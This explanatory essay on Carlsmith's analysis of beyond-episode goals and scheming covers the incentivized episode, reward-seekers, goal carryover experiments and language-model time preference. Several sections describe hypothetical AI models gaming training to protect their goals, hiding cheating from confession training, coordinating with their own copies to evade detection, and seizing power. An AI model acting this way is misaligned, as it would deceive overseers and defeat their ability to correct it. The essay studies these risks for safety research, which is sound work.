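Developers usually call a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation, an episode. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode and distinguishes it from the incentivized episode, the period over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training lasts six months, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than that, because no update can depend on later events. It is often much shorter.

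The incentivized episode can differ from the intuitive one. If we count each step of Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma as an episode, their outer training loop often made the incentivized episode longer than one step, because it favoured agents that gave up reward at one step to gain more at the next.

Training a language model adjusts the computation at each token partly according to how much it helps predict later tokens, so the incentivized episode is longer than a single token prediction. Developers can also lengthen the episode by accident. If staff lower a coding agent's reward when a bug appears in its code three weeks later, and training uses the corrected reward, the episode is at least three weeks long.

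A reader commenting on this part of Carlsmith's report objected that a definition cannot establish what training favours. Only events within the episode can cause updates, but those updates may still favour a longer-term goal if models with that goal tend to earn more reward. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen. "Get coins, ever" might be a simpler goal than "get coins in these ten minutes" and leave the model more capacity for finding coins. The incentivized episode therefore limits which consequences affect reward, but a model's goals may extend past it.

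### Why a goal might have no time limit

One reason to expect models to learn goals that extend beyond the training episode is that goals don't usually come with deadlines. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and limiting that goal to those five minutes would take something extra.

The model may also measure time differently from its developers. Carlsmith gives the example of an assistant that learns to finish tasks within 100 clicks or keystrokes. That might always take a few minutes in training, but it could take a month with a real user who goes on holiday halfway through. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, because a limit on clicks does not limit calendar time.

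Human evolution shows that a selection process can produce goals that extend further into the future than the outcomes it selects on. Some people care about what happens a trillion years from now, though natural selection has never acted on anything that distant. Carlsmith warns against relying much on this comparison, because those people usually arrived at such goals by reflecting on ethics. Many people never do this, and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

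The main reason to doubt that learned goals reach past the training horizon is that training does not directly push a model towards goals for after the episode, and it penalises the model whenever such a goal lowers its reward. If a model has five minutes to work on a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century, it gets no reward. Planning for later also wastes effort the model could have spent on the task, even if the plans never change what it does.

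Developers can strengthen this pressure by letting the coin-collecting agent choose between 5 coins now and 50 coins after the episode, and rewarding only the coins it collects now. An agent that wants coins over all time would take the 50, and training would make that choice less common. But this works reliably only while the agent doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, it might take the 5 coins so that training doesn't change its goal.

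A model can also lack beyond-episode goals without having any concept of an episode. For instance, it might aim to give honest answers and be indifferent to their consequences.

In another route to scheming, training would extend a model's goal further into the future because the longer-term goal gives the model a reason to behave well. Carlsmith is less sure about this route because training changes a model in tiny steps, each of which has to improve its reward. If a model's goal is to satisfy its curiosity over the next hour, extending the goal by a minute gives it no new reason to please its trainers. But people have been wrong before about what a series of small improvements can produce, as when they thought eyes could not evolve.

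### Training on long episodes

Carlsmith considers two ways developers might deliberately train for long-term results. One is to use long episodes. An agent might act on the first day of a month and be updated based on what has happened by the last day. It then learns to take the whole month into account, but training doesn't directly push it to care about the following month, so the basic argument against beyond-episode goals is as strong as it is for a five-minute episode.

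Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make goals that reach past the episode somewhat more likely. An agent trained on long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. Scheming may require many such habits as well as a long-term goal, and this agent already has some of them. Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future, but can't justify it. Simplicity doesn't obviously support the intuition, because "five minutes" is not clearly a simpler idea than "a month".

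Long episodes could increase risk even if the agent cares only about reward within the episode. If an episode lasts a month, an agent that wants as much reward as possible in that time has a reason to help take control of the reward process if the attempt would increase its reward within three weeks.

### Using short episodes to teach long-term aims

Long episodes are impractical for some goals. A company that wants an AI system to maximise its profit over a year can't wait a year for every reward. It could instead have managers reward each day's work according to how much they expect it to add to the year's profit. Carlsmith counts this as training with short episodes, because the updates depend on a forecast and not on the actual profit. MONA's approval scores are similar forecasts.

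The system might then learn to pursue profit over the year, a beyond-episode goal that the company wants it to have, or it might learn to pursue the managers' approval. If the managers are good judges and hard to manipulate, pursuing profit may earn at least as much reward as pursuing approval, because the system spends no effort on impressing them.

Carlsmith's main concern is that rewards based on forecasts may not distinguish between different long-term goals. Suppose one plan makes $10 million over three years, and another makes $11 million but pollutes a river in the third year. Managers who foresee the profits but not the pollution will reward the second plan more. Someone who waited three years would see the damage and could penalise it. The managers' rewards therefore can't separate "make money without harming anyone" from "make money by any means", and a system with the second goal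 is more likely to scheme.

This case seems more worrying than long episodes, because the developers are trying to create a goal that extends beyond the episode, and if they succeed, they can't check exactly what goal the system has. Carlsmith suggests that developers might instead build long-term agents out of trained models, without training the whole agent on whether it reaches its long-term goals.

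### Reward in this episode or in later ones

A model might also make reward itself its goal. On 12 March 2026, Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and a co-author analysed how far ahead this goal would reach in a post on the forum LessWrong. A within-episode reward-seeker pursues only reward that reinforces its current actions. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also pursues reward in other episodes, for instance for every copy of the same model.

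A model could learn to seek reward beyond the current episode before it learns to seek reward only within it. Most writing about AI refers to a model by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers often train a consistent character into it. When the model starts to want reward for itself, it may already count all its copies as itself, including those in other episodes.

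Further training would work against the goal of earning reward beyond the current episode if episodes affect one another. For example, some developers train models to confess, in a separate episode, to any cheating they did on a task. Suppose a confession earns 1 point, hiding the cheating earns nothing, and developers fix every trick that a model confesses to. If the trick would earn 0.2 points in each of the next 50 episodes, a model that seeks reward across episodes would give up 1 point now to keep earning those 10, while a model that seeks reward only within the current episode would confess. Because training rewards confession, it makes hiding less common, either by making the model seek reward only within the episode or by teaching it to confess so that it can keep its longer-term goal. When episodes are isolated from one another, as they mostly are in current training on tasks with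 checkable answers, this pressure is weak and the longer-term goal might survive without any such strategy.

A model that seeks only within-episode reward at the end of training may later come to seek reward beyond the episode. The two goals differ only in whose reward counts, so a small change in the model's concept of itself could turn one into the other. Notes that copies of the model leave for one another could cause this change after release, when most safety tests are already over.

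A model that seeks reward only within the current episode has little reason to hide its motives. It gains nothing from being released, so it would probably reveal them if a test rewarded honesty. To seize power, it would have to succeed within one episode or find a way to cooperate with copies that have different interests. But a model that seeks reward beyond the episode could coordinate with its copies over many episodes, evade detection, and turn down what developers are willing to give it in the hope of getting more.

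For models in the near future, Mallen and the co-author tentatively put 55% on the within-episode kind of reward-seeker, 25% on a beyond-episode kind that protects its goal during training, and 20% on a beyond-episode kind that doesn't. These percentages compare only the three kinds, so they are not estimates of how likely a model is to seek reward at all. They are judgements without direct measurements behind them, and by late June 2026 no comments on the post had challenged or supported them. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a follow-up from May 2026, Mallen describes the work as speculation, much of which might be wrong.

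### What experiments on small agents show

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical agents with different episode lengths or reward delays and measured how much weight they gave to outcomes after the episode. Such a test would also have to ensure that the agents can predict where the episode ends. Pardo and colleagues' agents learned routes longer than any of their training episodes, but only because their training treated the time limit as an interruption.

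The closest test is in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026). Agents had to identify a hidden answer and could first use tools that gave evidence about it. Each use reduced the reward for a correct answer. The researchers varied a discount factor that controlled how much later progress counted towards the reward for the current action.

Suppose an agent is 85% sure that the answer is A. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each test subtracts 0.01 and points to the right answer 80% of the time. If one test points to B, A is still more likely, at 59%, so a single test can't change the agent's answer. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore answers at once and earns 0.85 on average. An agent that plans further takes a test and, if it points to B, takes another. It answers B only if both tests point to B, and earns about 0.90 on average.

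With a discount factor of 0, Wu and colleagues' agents behaved most like a one-step planner. Somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, their choices began to match a full planner's more often. Above about 0.95, further increases made almost no difference. In a separate experiment, a small language model given tasks in ordinary English also acted like a one-step planner when rewarded only for immediate progress, and like a full planner when its reward depended on the final result.

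This is good evidence that the reward's time horizon changes how far ahead an agent plans within an episode. But the episode ended with the agent's answer, and its actions couldn't affect anything afterward. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents trained with the longer horizon would also have cared more about what happened after the episode.

### Goals left over from earlier training

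Modern language models go through several stages of training, so a goal from one stage might survive the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that find a coloured shape in a maze. They trained 12 agents on a single object and another 96 on one object and then in a second stage, usually with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

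The agents never had to choose between two objects during training, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and in 90% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents continued to value features of their first object after training on the second.

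Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the values of an object's features only until the object as a whole is valuable enough. Suppose a value of 4 is enough and all features are equally easy to learn.

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The red ring starts the second stage with a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only 1 to each of its features. The agent now values a blue cross at 2 and a blue ring at 1, so it prefers the cross, although its most recent training rewarded it for finding a ring.

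A model that learned to care about later outcomes before reinforcement learning began might keep that concern in the same way. This is an analogy, since every episode in the study had the same 200-step limit and no choice involved a delay. In these 96 runs, the second stage also contained only the new object, so the old preference never reduced the agent's reward. The results are therefore most relevant to a goal that extends beyond the episode and that later training never tests. They provide little evidence about such a goal when it repeatedly loses reward.

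### Knowing about the future and caring about it

An agent can act on a long-term goal only if it can predict the results of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that agents which are good enough at goals with several steps must have learned to predict their environment. The proof covers agents that can pursue any sequence of up to n sub-goals and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can estimate P with an error of at most

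√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. A competent agent tends to choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If P is 50% and δ is 10%, the estimate is within 25 percentage points for an agent that can handle 10 sub-goals, and within 7.5 points for one that can handle 100.

Richens and colleagues also proved that this doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can make perfect choices that reveal nothing about these probabilities, so it doesn't need to have learned them.

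The theorem supports one step in the argument for beyond-episode goals. Predictions of single steps can be chained, so if the environment keeps working the same way, an agent that learned them to complete 50-step tasks has information it could use to plan 5,000 steps ahead, past the end of an episode. But n counts sub-goals, not time, and a sub-goal may have no deadline, so the theorem doesn't link prediction accuracy to episode length.

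The proof also doesn't establish what the agent wants. An actuary can estimate how many people will die in 2060 without having any plans for that year. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, which an agent working on the internet can't.

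### Time preference in language models

Researchers have measured how language models weigh sooner and later rewards, usually by asking them to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. A common formula for people's choices is hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum x after a delay d is worth x/(1 + kd) today, and a larger k means less patience.

Studies disagree on whether language models discount the future more steeply than people do. *LLM economicus* (2024) found that every model it tested did. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates 3 to 8 times lower than the human value of about 0.013 per day. At the human rate, $100 in 60 days is worth $56 today, compared with $79 to $91 at the models' rates. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't show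 that models have become more patient.

Some models don't have a consistent preference to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models it tested did not follow the expected pattern of becoming more willing to wait as the later sum grows or the delay shrinks. However, *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the hyperbolic formula closely fits GPT-4o's choices and fits larger models better than smaller ones. It interprets this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future, because value falls slowly over long delays under hyperbolic discounting. At the human rate, $100 in ten years is still worth about $2. A fixed daily percentage discount that gives the same value at 60 days would make it worth practically nothing.

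Prompts can change these preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also shifted a small model's preference in either direction by altering its internal activity. That model handled deadlines badly, though. Offered one payment due in six months and another due in ten years, it chose the later one about half the time even when only the earlier one would arrive before the deadline, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options.

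None of these studies varied the training horizon. They compared finished models that differ in many ways, and the models' answers may mostly reflect what people have written about money. Questions about money also don't test what a model would give up for a later result. A model that recommends waiting ten years for a larger payment may be giving good financial advice without pursuing that outcome itself.

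### How much short-horizon systems could do

If short-horizon training usually produces short-horizon aims, developers could reduce the risk of scheming by avoiding long-horizon training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) suggests that a model seeking a good return on each action would be less likely to try to take over than one seeking reward over a whole episode. The two would normally behave the same way, so the first would be just as useful.

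Carlsmith thinks systems with short-term goals could do much of the work needed to make AI safe. They could find bugs in code, run brief experiments, test other models for weaknesses or write research papers that people check soon afterwards.

AI systems that want only immediate approval might also help with long-term projects. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. She can't work out how, but she can recognise a good next step, so the system can best win her approval by suggesting steps that would work. If it can fool her, she will probably get plans that look good but fail. That is much less dangerous than a plan for taking power, which the system would have no reason to make.

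The argument depends on a person being able to judge each step, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the most important tasks may be too hard for people to check. Developers may also fail to keep a system's goals short-term even if they try, or someone could easily turn a powerful system with short-term goals into one with long-term goals. Companies may also find that training directly for long-term goals works better.

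Developers also want a safe model to have some concern for the long term. An assistant should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, although its training may reward it only for conversations that last a few minutes. Carlsmith argues that people could sometimes protect against such harms themselves by checking what a short-term system proposes, but thinks developers may well train systems with long-term goals anyway.
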